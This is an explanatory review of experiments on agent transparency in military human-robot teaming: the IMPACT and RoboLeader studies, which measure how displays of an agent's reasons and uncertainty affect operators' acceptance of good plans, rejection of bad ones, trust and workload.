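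Participants may also have had little opportunity to benefit from the uncertainty information. The questions covered status, reasoning and predicted outcomes, so noticing that the robot was unsure about a hazard might not have raised their scores. They also could not reroute the robot in response to the warning. Uncertainty information proved more useful in the IMPACT experiments, where people chose between plans.

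A small drop in trust might be appropriate, since the fullest display showed where the robot was unsure. Cha and colleagues suggest that seeing this uncertainty may have helped people calibrate their trust, but we can't tell from average trust scores whether it did.

### From watching to intervening

Participants in both experiments watched the robot but did not approve or overrule its decisions. Boyce and colleagues call their task "primarily passive", and Bhaskara notes that Selkowitz and colleagues' participants did not choose between plans, unlike those in several other transparency studies. Better SAGAT scores therefore show that people knew more about the robot, but the experiments did not test whether they would have stopped it at the right moment.

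Suppose the robot leaves the road to save time, and the display predicts a severe loss of battery power. A soldier could read the display, answer every question about this decision correctly, and still let the robot go ahead. To intervene well, the soldier would also have to judge that the squad needs the battery more than the time, know of a better route, and act before the robot had gone too far.

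A third experiment introduced a robot that made mistakes. In Cha and colleagues' example, the squad gets down to crawl under an obstacle, and the robot mistakes this for a reaction to incoming fire and responds accordingly. In the more transparent condition, a second panel showed the logic behind the robot's goal, reasoning and predictions, for example, that it had seen the squad lie down. According to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people's confidence in the robot fell after it made a mistake, even when it showed its reasoning.

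That is a reasonable response to an unreliable robot. The explanation could still be useful if it let a soldier correct the robot's misunderstanding before the robot acted on it. Chen and her co-authors planned to add controls to the panel so that people could, for example, change the priority of the robot's constraints. An experimenter could then count how often people corrected a mistaken robot and how often they interfered with one that was right.

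## Choosing between an agent's plans in the IMPACT experiments

The students who watched the Autonomous Squad Member could not overrule it. In another series of experiments based on the SAT model, an agent proposed two plans and the participant chose between them. This let the researchers count how often people accepted good advice and how often they rejected bad advice. The experiments were part of IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project in which one person directs drones, ground robots and boats to defend a military base.

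### Calling a play

IMPACT is also the name of the project's prototype control station, which the Air Force Research Laboratory developed for trained military personnel. Its operators "call plays", which are templates for jobs that one or more vehicles can do, such as watching a building or checking a road. The operator names the play and the place, as an American football coach calls a move the players already know, and the software works out the remaining details.

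*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of an operator who calls for air surveillance of a building. An agent compares the drones' arrival times and fuel and recommends a drone. An algorithm then finds a route that avoids no-fly zones. Once the drone is on its way, a third program monitors the play and alerts the operator if the drone will be late.

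Operators can also do more of the planning themselves. They can set conditions the agent may not know about, such as poor visibility that calls for a different sensor, or steer a vehicle by hand. An operator who spots a bad assumption can change it and get a new plan.

*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that the IMPACT station let one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively. A later version, Allied IMPACT, went through field trials at Jervis Bay in Australia in November 2018. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes one operator managing 17 vehicles, six of them real. Seven military experts watched an experienced operator in the live trials and operated the system themselves in the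 simulated ones.

On average, operators completed more than 92 per cent of the mission and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. Their workload was acceptable, although they dropped some less important tasks. Six of the seven experts thought the concept had great value for future operations. Their trust in the system varied, and Pongracic and colleagues suspect this was because the system was immature or the experts didn't fully understand it.

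Allied IMPACT could explain its recommendations on demand through an on-screen narrator. But the trials tested the whole system at once, so they can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's choices. Finding out requires an experiment in which people make the same kind of choice with and without an explanation.

### One mission, two plans

For those experiments, the researchers used a much simpler simulation with college students. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* explains that they could quickly reconfigure its simulated agent to give more or less of the information in the SAT model. The agent made the plans and the students chose between them, without using the Air Force's control station or building plays of their own.

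Before a mission, Bhaskara writes, the participant watched the vehicles' positions and status while four messages came in. These were patrol reports, vehicle updates or notes on what the commander wanted, and only two mattered for the mission ahead. When the mission arrived, the agent offered Plan A, its recommendation, and Plan B, its second choice. The participant weighed the vehicles' speed, capabilities and coverage of the area against what the messages had said, and picked a plan.

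Suppose the mission is to investigate a boat near the base. Plan A sends the fastest drone, and Plan B sends a slower one with a better camera. According to one message, the commander wants the boat's registration number and is in no hurry. A second message is a warning of haze over the water. The agent, which has neither message, recommends Plan A, but the right choice is Plan B.

If the screen shows only the two plans, the participant has to guess why the agent prefers Plan A and may assume that it has already allowed for the haze. If the screen also shows that the agent chose Plan A for its speed, the participant can see that speed is the wrong priority here.

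### Mercado's experiment

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave each participant eight missions with each of three displays. In each set of eight, the agent's recommendation was right five times. The other three recommendations were wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, as in the example of the boat.

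The simplest display named the task and showed the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a "sprocket", a kind of pie chart whose wedges varied in size and colour to show factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon transparent and stating the uncertain factor in words.

The last column of the table below combines the two rates to give the average number of right choices in eight missions. Someone who accepted every recommendation would choose correctly in five.

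| Display | Hits | Correct rejections | Right choices out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

When the agent showed only its plan, people did barely better than if they had accepted every plan. They rejected about a quarter of the good plans and accepted nearly half of the bad ones. When the agent also gave its reasons, correct acceptances rose by 11 percentage points and correct rejections by 12.

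The fullest display raised hits only from 87 to 89 per cent, which Bhaskara notes was not a reliable difference, but it raised correct rejections by another 14 points. The uncertainty information may have drawn attention to the weak points of a plan. Hits did not fall, which suggests that it did not also make people nervous about good plans.

Since both rates rose, people had become better at telling good plans from bad ones, not simply more willing to accept advice. Signal-detection measures confirm this. Sensitivity (d′) is the hit rate minus the rate of accepting wrong advice, after converting both to standard scores. Calculated roughly from the group averages, d′ improves greatly, from 0.8 with the plan alone to 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with the fullest display. Bias (c) stays between about −0.2 and −0.3, a slight leaning towards acceptance, so people's general willingness to accept advice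 changed little.

This result is the clearest support for the SAT model so far, because it concerns decisions and not just knowledge. But each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display, so the rise in correct rejections from 67 to 81 per cent amounts to less than one extra correct rejection for every two participants. In some later studies, correct rejections did not improve.

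Decisions took no longer with the fuller displays, and workload did not increase on subjective or objective measures. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* contrasts this result with an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets with the help of an automated system. Information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty made them more accurate, but it also slowed them down and added to their workload. The results may differ because Mercado's participants had to compare the two plans anyway, and seeing the reasons saved them some of that work.

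Trust also increased, though according to Bhaskara only when the display included uncertainty. Chen's group suggests that people trust an agent more when it reports uncertainty because they come to trust its ability to recognise its own limits. The evidence for better calibration is that the people who gave the agent higher trust ratings also rejected more of its bad plans. The higher ratings are not themselves evidence of this, because the agent was equally reliable with every display.

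### Separating predictions from uncertainty

It is unclear which of the additions in Mercado and colleagues' fullest display produced the 14-point rise in correct rejections. Chen's group describes the display as adding predictions, including uncertainty, whereas Bhaskara found that it added only uncertainty. If Bhaskara is right, the rise had little to do with telling people what would happen next.

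A second experiment tried to separate the effects of predictions and uncertainty information. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, tested 53 students on a similar base-defence task. According to Chen's group, the first display showed the plan and the reasons (levels 1+2), the second added predictions (1+2+3), and the third added uncertainty (1+2+3+U). The paper's abstract describes the conditions differently, as basic information, then reasons, then uncertainties. However, Bhaskara quotes an earlier report of the experiment that includes the wording of a separate prediction layer, which supports the first account.

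Bhaskara's examples come from a search for a man, with a drone called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther:

- *Reasons.* Hawk is the fastest drone, and Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both are good at searching when visibility is poor. A panel also shows how much weight the agent gives to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage.
- *Predictions.* Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should make good speed on the base road. The panel now shows how well each plan should do on each of the four factors.
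- *Uncertainty.* The agent doesn't know how long the search will take, and it "assumes that the man will be found quickly".

Each layer gives the participant something different to check. If a message reports that the base road is closed, the prediction about Panther is wrong. If a message reports that the man is hiding, the assumption of a quick search is wrong, and the plan that can keep vehicles out for longer may be better. The participant could in principle have worked this out from the weight given to fuel, but stating the assumption makes it much easier to see.

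Accuracy differed between the displays and was highest with the fullest one (F(2,104) = 10.31, partial η² = .17). The F value compares the variation between displays with the variation left over by chance, and 10.31 is well above what chance would normally produce. The choice of display accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy, after setting aside differences in ability between participants. That is a large effect by the usual conventions, and larger than the effects on awareness in the experiment with the supply-carrying robot.

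An overall test like this shows that the displays differ, but not which step made the difference. In the earlier report that Bhaskara reviewed, hits were lowest with reasons and highest with uncertainty, but the report gave no statistical test. The order of the results favours showing uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence that adding uncertainty to predictions helps, which the new design made it possible to test.

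Uncertainty information had not measurably helped the students who watched the robot, perhaps because they could not act on it. In the IMPACT experiments, a student who learned that Plan A relied on a doubtful assumption could choose Plan B.

Chen's group calls the second experiment a replication of the first, but they differ in several ways:

| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
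|---|---|---|
| Simplest display | Plan alone | Plan and reasons |
| Content of "level 3" | Uncertainty, perhaps with predictions | Predictions without uncertainty |
| Where the explanations appeared | Text, a pie chart and icons on the map | Mainly text and sliding bars below the map |
| Decision time | No increase | Some seconds longer |
| Workload | No increase | No significant increase |
| Perceived usability | Rose | Fell with uncertainty |
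| Trust that rose | In the agent's suggestions and decisions | In the agent's analysis of information |

The second experiment did not retest the first experiment's main finding, that showing the agent's reasons is better than showing the plan alone, because every student in it saw the reasons. "Level 3" also refers to different content in each experiment, an ambiguity that Skraaning and colleagues criticised in the SAT literature, so the two results don't simply add up to support for level 3. In both experiments, people chose best with the fullest display tested and did not find it more work.

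The experiments produced different results for response time. Stowers and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra reading and consider it minor. The redesigned screen, which moved most of the explanation off the map, may also have contributed. How much a delay of several seconds matters depends on the job. It would make little difference when operators take 100 seconds to respond to an intruder, as they did at Jervis Bay, but it could be serious for an operator who has only half a minute to decide.

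### Critical and complimentary agents

An agent can describe the same facts in different ways, for example by saying that Plan A is faster or that Plan B is slower. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) tested whether such framing matters when an agent helps to plan missions. They compared a critical agent with a complimentary one at different levels of transparency.

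People had a higher opinion of the critical agent and trusted it more at every level of transparency. The difference was especially large when the agent revealed little about itself. Perhaps a critical agent seems to have considered the options more carefully. When people can't see an agent's reasoning, its tone may be one of the few signs of how careful it was.

A designer who judged displays by trust ratings alone would therefore make the agent more critical, even if that didn't help operators catch bad plans. The result also complicates the comparison between displays in the other two experiments, because an agent that lists its uncertainties also sounds more self-critical. Some of the extra trust in Mercado and colleagues' fullest display could have come from this change in tone. The rise in correct rejections is harder to explain that way, because people who simply trusted the agent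 more would accept more of its bad plans.

### If the agent were usually right

The agent in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was wrong in three missions out of eight. Few armed forces would deploy an agent that unreliable, and applying the experiment's figures to a more reliable one takes some arithmetic.

If the agent is right with probability *p*, a person who accepts every plan is also right with probability *p*. A person who performs as well as the participants did with the fullest display is right with probability 0.89*p* + 0.81(1 − *p*). Checking the plans therefore produces more right choices than accepting them all only when *p* is below about 0.88. Above that, the good plans that people wrongly reject outnumber the bad ones they catch.

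At the same rates, people checking an agent that errs once in fifty plans would reject about five good plans and have a four-in-five chance of catching the bad one. The break-even point is about 84 per cent when the display gives reasons but no uncertainty, and about 70 per cent when it shows only the plan. The fuller displays therefore make human checking worthwhile for more reliable agents than the simple display does, but not for very reliable ones if all mistakes count equally.

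The two kinds of mistake are seldom equally serious. Rejecting a good plan may only mean that a slightly slower drone goes out, while accepting a bad one may let an intruder reach the fuel pier. If a wrongly accepted plan does ten times as much harm as a wrongly rejected one, the five lost plans are an acceptable loss. People's rates would also change with the agent's reliability. If it were nearly always right, they would probably accept its plans more readily, which would mean more hits and fewer correct rejections. We can't tell from an experiment in which the agent was wrong three times in eight whether seeing its reasons and uncertainty would keep people alert in that situation.

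### Outside information and inexperienced operators

Every time the agent erred in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, it had planned sensibly from the information it had but lacked something the participant knew. An explanation should help most with this type of error, as with the ferry channel in the harbour search. Such errors are also realistic, since a commander's wishes often reach a person before they reach a machine. But an agent may also misread a sensor or miscalculate, and the operator may then have no message that contradicts it.

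The supporting information was also always accurate, so participants could rely on the agent's stated reasons even when its recommendation was wrong. Other agents may not give such reliable reasons. Participants who saw what was wrong with Plan A also always had a sound alternative in Plan B.

Finally, the participants were students. Trained operators already know which drone is fastest and which has the better camera, so they would already know some of what the students learned from the agent's reasons, and the experiments may exaggerate the benefit. But experienced operators also know more that the agent doesn't, so they have more to check its reasons against. The benefit for professionals could be smaller or larger, and we can't tell which from results with students.

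The workload finding is the least likely to carry over unchanged. The students dealt with one planning decision at a time and had few messages to remember. An operator who calls plays for a dozen vehicles has to keep track of earlier plays while judging the next one. The operators at Jervis Bay were already dropping tasks to keep up, so they would have to take time from other work to read an explanation.

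## Reasoning reports and complacency in the RoboLeader experiments

In the IMPACT experiments, people who saw an agent's reasons caught more of its mistakes. But explanations could also lead people to catch fewer mistakes if they take them as a sign that the agent has already done the checking. Experiments with an agent called RoboLeader tested for this complacency. In one, a two-word reason cut the number of wrong proposals that people accepted by about two-thirds, but adding one more detail reversed most of that reduction.

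### One agent between the operator and the robots

Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management*, contrast systems that divide the work among several agents, such as the IMPACT station, with simpler ones in which an operator controls several vehicles through a single agent. RoboLeader, which Chen, Barnes and Qu described in 2010, is one of the simpler systems. The robots can steer themselves and avoid collisions, but they do little planning of their own. The operator deals only with RoboLeader, which collects information from the robots, works out new routes when conditions change, and sends each robot its waypoints. If a road is blocked, the operator considers one proposal from RoboLeader instead of redirecting several robots.

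Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) summarise the earlier experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. In 2010, operators completed their missions faster with RoboLeader than without it, but they were no better at spotting targets. Later studies found that the agent could reduce workload and improve performance. Operators with better spatial ability tended to spot more targets and know more about their surroundings, and those who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention multitasked more easily.

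A 2013 experiment varied how much RoboLeader did by itself. Researchers often describe such differences with a ten-level scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At the lowest level, the person makes every decision. In the middle, the system carries out its plan only if the person approves. One level higher, it proceeds unless the person vetoes the plan in time, and at the top it decides and acts without the person. Giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve awareness or performance, and performance sometimes fell at the highest level tested. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that operators working with a highly autonomous RoboLeader showed automation bias, going along with the agent when they should have overruled it.

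Wright and her co-authors could not tell why. The operators may have stopped checking, or they may have realised that they knew too little to overrule the agent with confidence. A display of the agent's reasons might help in either case, by drawing operators back into the decision or giving them grounds to disagree.

### Guiding a convoy

Wright and colleagues tested this in two experiments, which Wright (2016) also reported in a doctoral dissertation. Each had 60 participants, averaging about 21 years old, recruited through a university in Florida. Participants guided a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone through a simulated city. Map icons marked possible hazards ahead, such as a bomb, a sniper, fog or heavy traffic. When the convoy came near one, RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route.

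Each participant completed three half-hour missions. In each mission, RoboLeader made six proposals, of which four were right and two were wrong. To recognise a wrong proposal, participants needed the text messages from command, which confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. For example, if command had written that the fog had lifted, a detour was unnecessary.

Participants therefore had all the information they needed to choose the route without RoboLeader's help, but they had to find or remember the one relevant message. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants also watched the vehicles' camera feeds for threats and answered 18 questions in each mission about their surroundings, their choices and the safety of the route. Even so, five people fell asleep during the two experiments, and the researchers left them out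 of the results.

Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, after which the simulation paused until they had decided. This removed much of the time pressure a real convoy crew would face.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20 and gave each group a different version of RoboLeader's message. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, give the wording:

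- *Notification:* "Change to convoy path recommended."
- *Reason:* the same message, followed by "Activity in area: Dense Fog."
- *Reason and age:* the same again, followed by "TOR: 1 [h]". TOR stands for "time of report", and the figure means that RoboLeader received the information an hour ago.

The versions differ only in how much they reveal about the agent's reasoning, which is level 2 of the SAT model. None of them includes a prediction of what will happen on either route. The researchers added the age of the information to encourage people to judge its quality instead of simply responding to it.

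### What the reason changed

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the original route but nothing about the detour. The sensitivity scores in the table are rough calculations from the group averages.

| Message | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals rejected (of 12) | Sensitivity (d′) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 54.4 |
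| Reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 61.6 |

People who saw only the notification accepted more than half of the wrong proposals, while those who also saw the reason accepted fewer than one in five (p = .001). Those who saw the reason rejected hardly any more of the right proposals than the others did, so it seems to have helped them tell right proposals from wrong ones and not just made them more suspicious.

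The effect on overall performance was smaller. Correct choices rose from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .053). Someone who accepted every proposal would have scored 12.

The reason helped even though the fog was already on the map, perhaps because it worked as a reminder. A person who reads "Dense Fog" when making the decision knows to look for a message from command about fog. If RoboLeader only recommends a change, they first have to work out which hazard it is responding to.

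Adding the age of the report raised average wrong acceptances back to 2.65, significantly more than with the reason alone (p = .016). But results varied widely within the group shown the age. It included six of the twelve people in the experiment who made the right choice all 18 times, and most of the people who accepted more than half of the wrong proposals despite having been given a reason. The age therefore did not impair everyone's judgement equally, and it may not have affected some people at all.

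Wright and colleagues treat wrong acceptances as a measure of complacency, but they told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. A participant who had checked carefully and was still unsure whether the fog had lifted might therefore accept the detour because it carried no apparent risk. This makes the overall number of wrong acceptances a doubtful measure of complacency, especially since being given a single proposal to accept or reject may already favour acceptance. The instructions don't explain the differences between the three groups, however, because all of them had the same instructions.

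### Trust moved the other way

The group given only the reason made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader least. Its average trust score was 54.4, compared with 61.6 for the group also told the age of the information, a statistically significant difference (p = .029). The notification group fell in between. Usability ratings were also lowest for the reason alone, at about 41 out of 56, compared with 46 or 47 for the other two versions. A designer who chose the message with the highest trust or usability ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

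The lower trust may reflect how many of RoboLeader's mistakes people noticed. Someone who recognises five of the six wrong proposals knows that RoboLeader is often wrong, while someone who unknowingly accepts three has noticed only half of its mistakes. The lower rating would then be better calibrated, but the experiment can't confirm this because RoboLeader's reliability never varied.

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust and accuracy rose together, perhaps because the agent reported its uncertainty. RoboLeader never did so, and the age of a report is only an indirect sign that its information may be out of date.

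The researchers also measured workload, using the NASA-TLX questionnaire and an eye tracker. Questionnaire scores did not differ reliably between the groups overall. The eye tracker recorded pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and how often and how long participants' eyes rested on one point. It produced complete records for only 36 of the 60 participants, and none of these measures differed reliably either. Decisions took about eight seconds on average with every version of the message.

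### When people could see both routes

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map showed hazards on the detour as well as on the original route, so RoboLeader gave longer reasons. A typical message listed "Potential IED (H), Potential Sniper (M), Dense Fog (L)". An IED is an improvised bomb, and the letters show whether each hazard had high, medium or low weight in the recommendation. The fullest version also gave the age of each report.

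| Message | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals rejected (of 12) | Sensitivity (d′) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 51.0 |
| Reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 51.8 |
| Reasons and ages | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 52.0 |

This time the message made no reliable difference to people's choices or trust. Even those who saw only the notification accepted one wrong proposal in six, compared with more than half in the first experiment. People who know enough about the situation seem able to catch an agent's mistakes without being told its reasons.

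The third column of the table suggests otherwise, because people in the second experiment also rejected nearly a third of RoboLeader's correct proposals, while those in the first rejected fewer than a tenth. In the notification groups, sensitivity was almost the same in both experiments. The extra information on the map made people more inclined to reject proposals, but hardly any better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Overall, they scored just over 13 out of 18, not much more than the 12 they would have scored by accepting every proposal.

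Wright and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The map showed one hazard on the original route and two on the detour, so at each decision people had more reasons to reject the detour than to accept it. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the two experiments hard to compare. The second experiment also added the weights to RoboLeader's reasons while changing what people knew about the routes.

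Pupil size gave one sign that the reasons made the task easier. In the 52 people with usable eye-tracking records, pupils averaged 3.77 millimetres across with the notification and about 3.45 with either of the longer messages. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = .045), and there was no matching difference in workload on the questionnaire. The weights may have saved people some effort in comparing the routes, even if they did not lead to better choices.

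### Does a tendency to complacency matter?

Before each experiment, participants filled in the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to automation. Scores run from 16 to 80, and the researchers compared participants who scored above the sample median with those who scored below it.

In the first experiment, low and high scorers performed alike. In the second, low scorers rejected more of the wrong proposals (p = .008). The two groups did not differ when RoboLeader gave only a notification, but low scorers did better when it gave reasons, with or without ages. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* concludes that RoboLeader's reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

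That conclusion goes further than the statistics allow. A message's effect depends on a person's tendency to complacency only if the gap between high and low scorers differs from one message to another. Wright and colleagues tested for this and found no reliable difference. The groups were also small and uneven, with only five low scorers among the 20 people who saw reasons without ages. Nobody in the second experiment scored above 47, and the midpoint of the scale is 48, so even the high scorers were not especially complacent by the questionnaire's standard.

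It is also unclear what the questionnaire measures. A complacent person would be expected to trust an agent too much and accept both its good and bad advice. In the second experiment, high scorers trusted RoboLeader less than low scorers did, and they rejected more of its correct proposals and accepted more of its incorrect ones. This could just as well reflect less skill or less effort. In the older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, high scorers actually detected more of the automation's failures. The questionnaire is therefore not yet a sound basis for deciding who should see which display.

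Tests of ability also gave mixed results, and no trait predicted overall route choices in both experiments. In the first experiment, people who were good at rotating objects in their minds chose routes better, and the advantage was clearest in the group that saw only the reason. In the second experiment, that ability made no difference to route choices. People with a good sense of direction chose better, as did people who said they could control their attention, while people with less working memory accepted more wrong proposals. The researchers tested several traits against many outcomes, so some of these links may be due to chance.

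### Why did the age of the report do harm?

Bhaskara interprets the drop in performance, along with the awareness results from the Autonomous Squad Member, as a sign that people may have had too much to take in. Wright and colleagues had also predicted that reasoning information would help up to a point and then become a burden. But in the first experiment, the extra information was only one abbreviation and one number, and people who saw it did not report a higher workload. On average, they reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw the reason alone, although these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. They also answered questions about what the convoy had passed more accurately, which is hard to reconcile with being overwhelmed.

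Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where the fullest message listed several hazards, each with a weight and an age. People who read it spotted about 40 targets on average, compared with 48 for those who read the reasons without ages (p = .052). But in this experiment, unlike in the first, adding the ages did not reliably increase wrong acceptances.

Wright and colleagues considered ambiguity the more likely explanation. They had told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. An hour-old report of fog might be recent enough to rely on or old enough that the fog has probably gone. Participants who settled on a sensible rule could have done well and others badly, which would fit the wide spread of scores. Ambiguity could also explain why participants erred towards acceptance in the first experiment, since they believed the detour was at least as safe. The harbour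 planner's report avoided this problem by also stating the assumption behind the plan and what would happen if that assumption was wrong.

The usability ratings fit this explanation less well. The survey asked whether the display was confusing and whether people felt lost using it. If the age had puzzled them, they should have rated usability lower, but the ratings were about five points higher than with the reason alone. However, people can misread a number without finding it confusing.

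A third explanation is that people relied on the fuller message instead of checking. Giving a reason and its age with a recommendation makes the agent seem careful, so people may have felt less need to look for command's message themselves. This would explain their higher trust and lower frustration, and also why they knew more about their surroundings, since they would have had more attention to spare. Wright and colleagues suspect that people in this group watched the surroundings at the expense of the route. However, a reason without an age should have had some of the same effect, and it did the opposite, so the age would have to be especially reassuring for this explanation to hold.

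For the first experiment, ambiguity and reduced checking both seem more likely explanations than overload, and they may have acted in combination. A person who didn't know how to interpret "1 [h]" could still have been reassured by it.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Every participant would see the same message from the agent, with the reason and the age, but half would first learn a rule for using the age, for example that a message from command overrides any older report. If ambiguity was the problem, the people who knew the rule should accept about as few wrong proposals as those who saw the reason alone. If the rule made no difference, the next step would be to record where people looked just before they decided. People who relied on the agent's message instead of checking would seldom look at command's messages, while people with too much to take in would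 look at them and still choose wrongly.

Wright and colleagues used an eye tracker to gauge workload, averaging its measurements over whole missions. But the equipment also logged where each person was looking, synchronized with the record of their decisions. If the researchers still have those logs, they could check whether people who accepted a wrong proposal had looked at the message that contradicted it.

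## Accepting correct advice and catching wrong advice

In experiments with uncrewed vehicles, researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have repeatedly found that people given a fuller display accept more of an agent's good plans but reject about as many of its bad ones as before. This can count as an improvement because of how sensitivity and bias are calculated.

### Calculating sensitivity and bias

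Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) both combine the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. An operator who accepts good and bad advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice.

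Suppose an agent is right in 75 missions out of 100. A new display raises the share of correct advice an operator accepts (hits) from 80 to 90 per cent, but the share of wrong advice the operator rejects (correct rejections) stays at 60 per cent.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 90% |
| Correct rejections | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.51 |
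| Right choices out of 100 | 75 | 82.5 |
| Bad plans caught out of 25 | 15 | 15 |

Sensitivity rises because d′ measures the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which widens whether hits go up or false alarms go down. The change in c shows that the operator has also become more willing to agree. With the same d′ of 1.53 but the old bias, hits would have been about 86 per cent and correct rejections 68 per cent, and the operator would have caught two more bad plans.

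Leaning towards acceptance isn't necessarily a fault, because if an agent is right three times in four, a plan that looks doubtful is still quite likely to be good. In the standard model, the value of c that produces the most right choices is the natural logarithm of the odds that the advice is wrong, divided by d′. Here the odds are 1 to 3, so the best c with the new display is about −0.72, which is further towards acceptance than the operator went. But this calculation treats accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one as equally serious. If accepting a bad plan did three times as much harm, the best c would be zero.

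### A fuller display that caught no more mistakes

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates 200 missions each. In every mission, the student chose between two vehicles by comparing how soon they would arrive, how much fuel they would use and how easily others could spot them. The importance of each factor varied between missions. Map symbols showed conditions such as rain and their effects, but only conditions on a vehicle's path mattered.

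An agent called the Recommender labelled its choice Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. The agent was wrong in a quarter of the missions. After each mission, students learned whether they and the agent had been right.

Each student used each of two displays for 100 missions. The simpler one, roughly level 1 of the SAT model, was a table whose taller rows marked the factors the agent treated as more important. The more detailed one, roughly levels 1+2+3, also marked which vehicle the agent rated better on each factor and showed its calculations as bar graphs. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions the agent had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each. A green outline marked the better vehicle.

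When the agent gave wrong advice, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect, and an attentive reader of the fuller display could see this. Suppose a boat needs 23 minutes to reach the search area and a drone needs 20, but rain on the drone's path will add six. If there is no rain symbol above the drone's bar, the agent has missed the rain, and the green outline is around the wrong vehicle. If the symbol appears with "+2" beside it, the agent has miscalculated the delay. The reader then has to work out whether the error changes which plan is best, because about a tenth of the agent's correct recommendations also contained an error too small to do so.

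| | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 58 | 61 |

Every difference in the table is statistically reliable except the one in correct rejections, and the effect on hits was the largest. In 100 missions, students accepted about four more good plans with the fuller display, but they caught about 18 of the 25 bad ones with either display.

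The students had been right about 83 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without the agent. They did no better with the simpler display, even though they'd had more practice by then.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that greater transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice, but the change in bias alone does not show that the students became careless. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best bias (c) would have been about −0.6 with the simpler display and −0.5 with the fuller one. By that standard, the students agreed with the advice less readily than they should have with either display, but they came closer to the ideal with the fuller one.

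### Why stating the agent's confidence did not help

About half of the students also saw how confident the agent was in each recommendation. In training, they learned that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and the agent's accuracy matched these figures. But these students did no better than the others, and their speed, workload and trust were much the same.

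The students did pay attention to the labels. When the agent was labelled somewhat confident, they accepted 87 per cent of its good plans and rejected 74 per cent of its bad ones. When it was labelled highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent and rejected only 64 per cent. Their bias moved from −0.23 to −0.53 but their sensitivity hardly changed, so the labels affected how willing they were to agree, not how well they judged the plans. Each label appeared in half of the missions, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

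The labels also offered students little benefit. Even a somewhat confident recommendation was more likely to be right than wrong, so the label alone was never a good reason to reject it. If students had accepted every highly confident recommendation without checking it, they would have made 45 right choices out of 50 instead of about 44.

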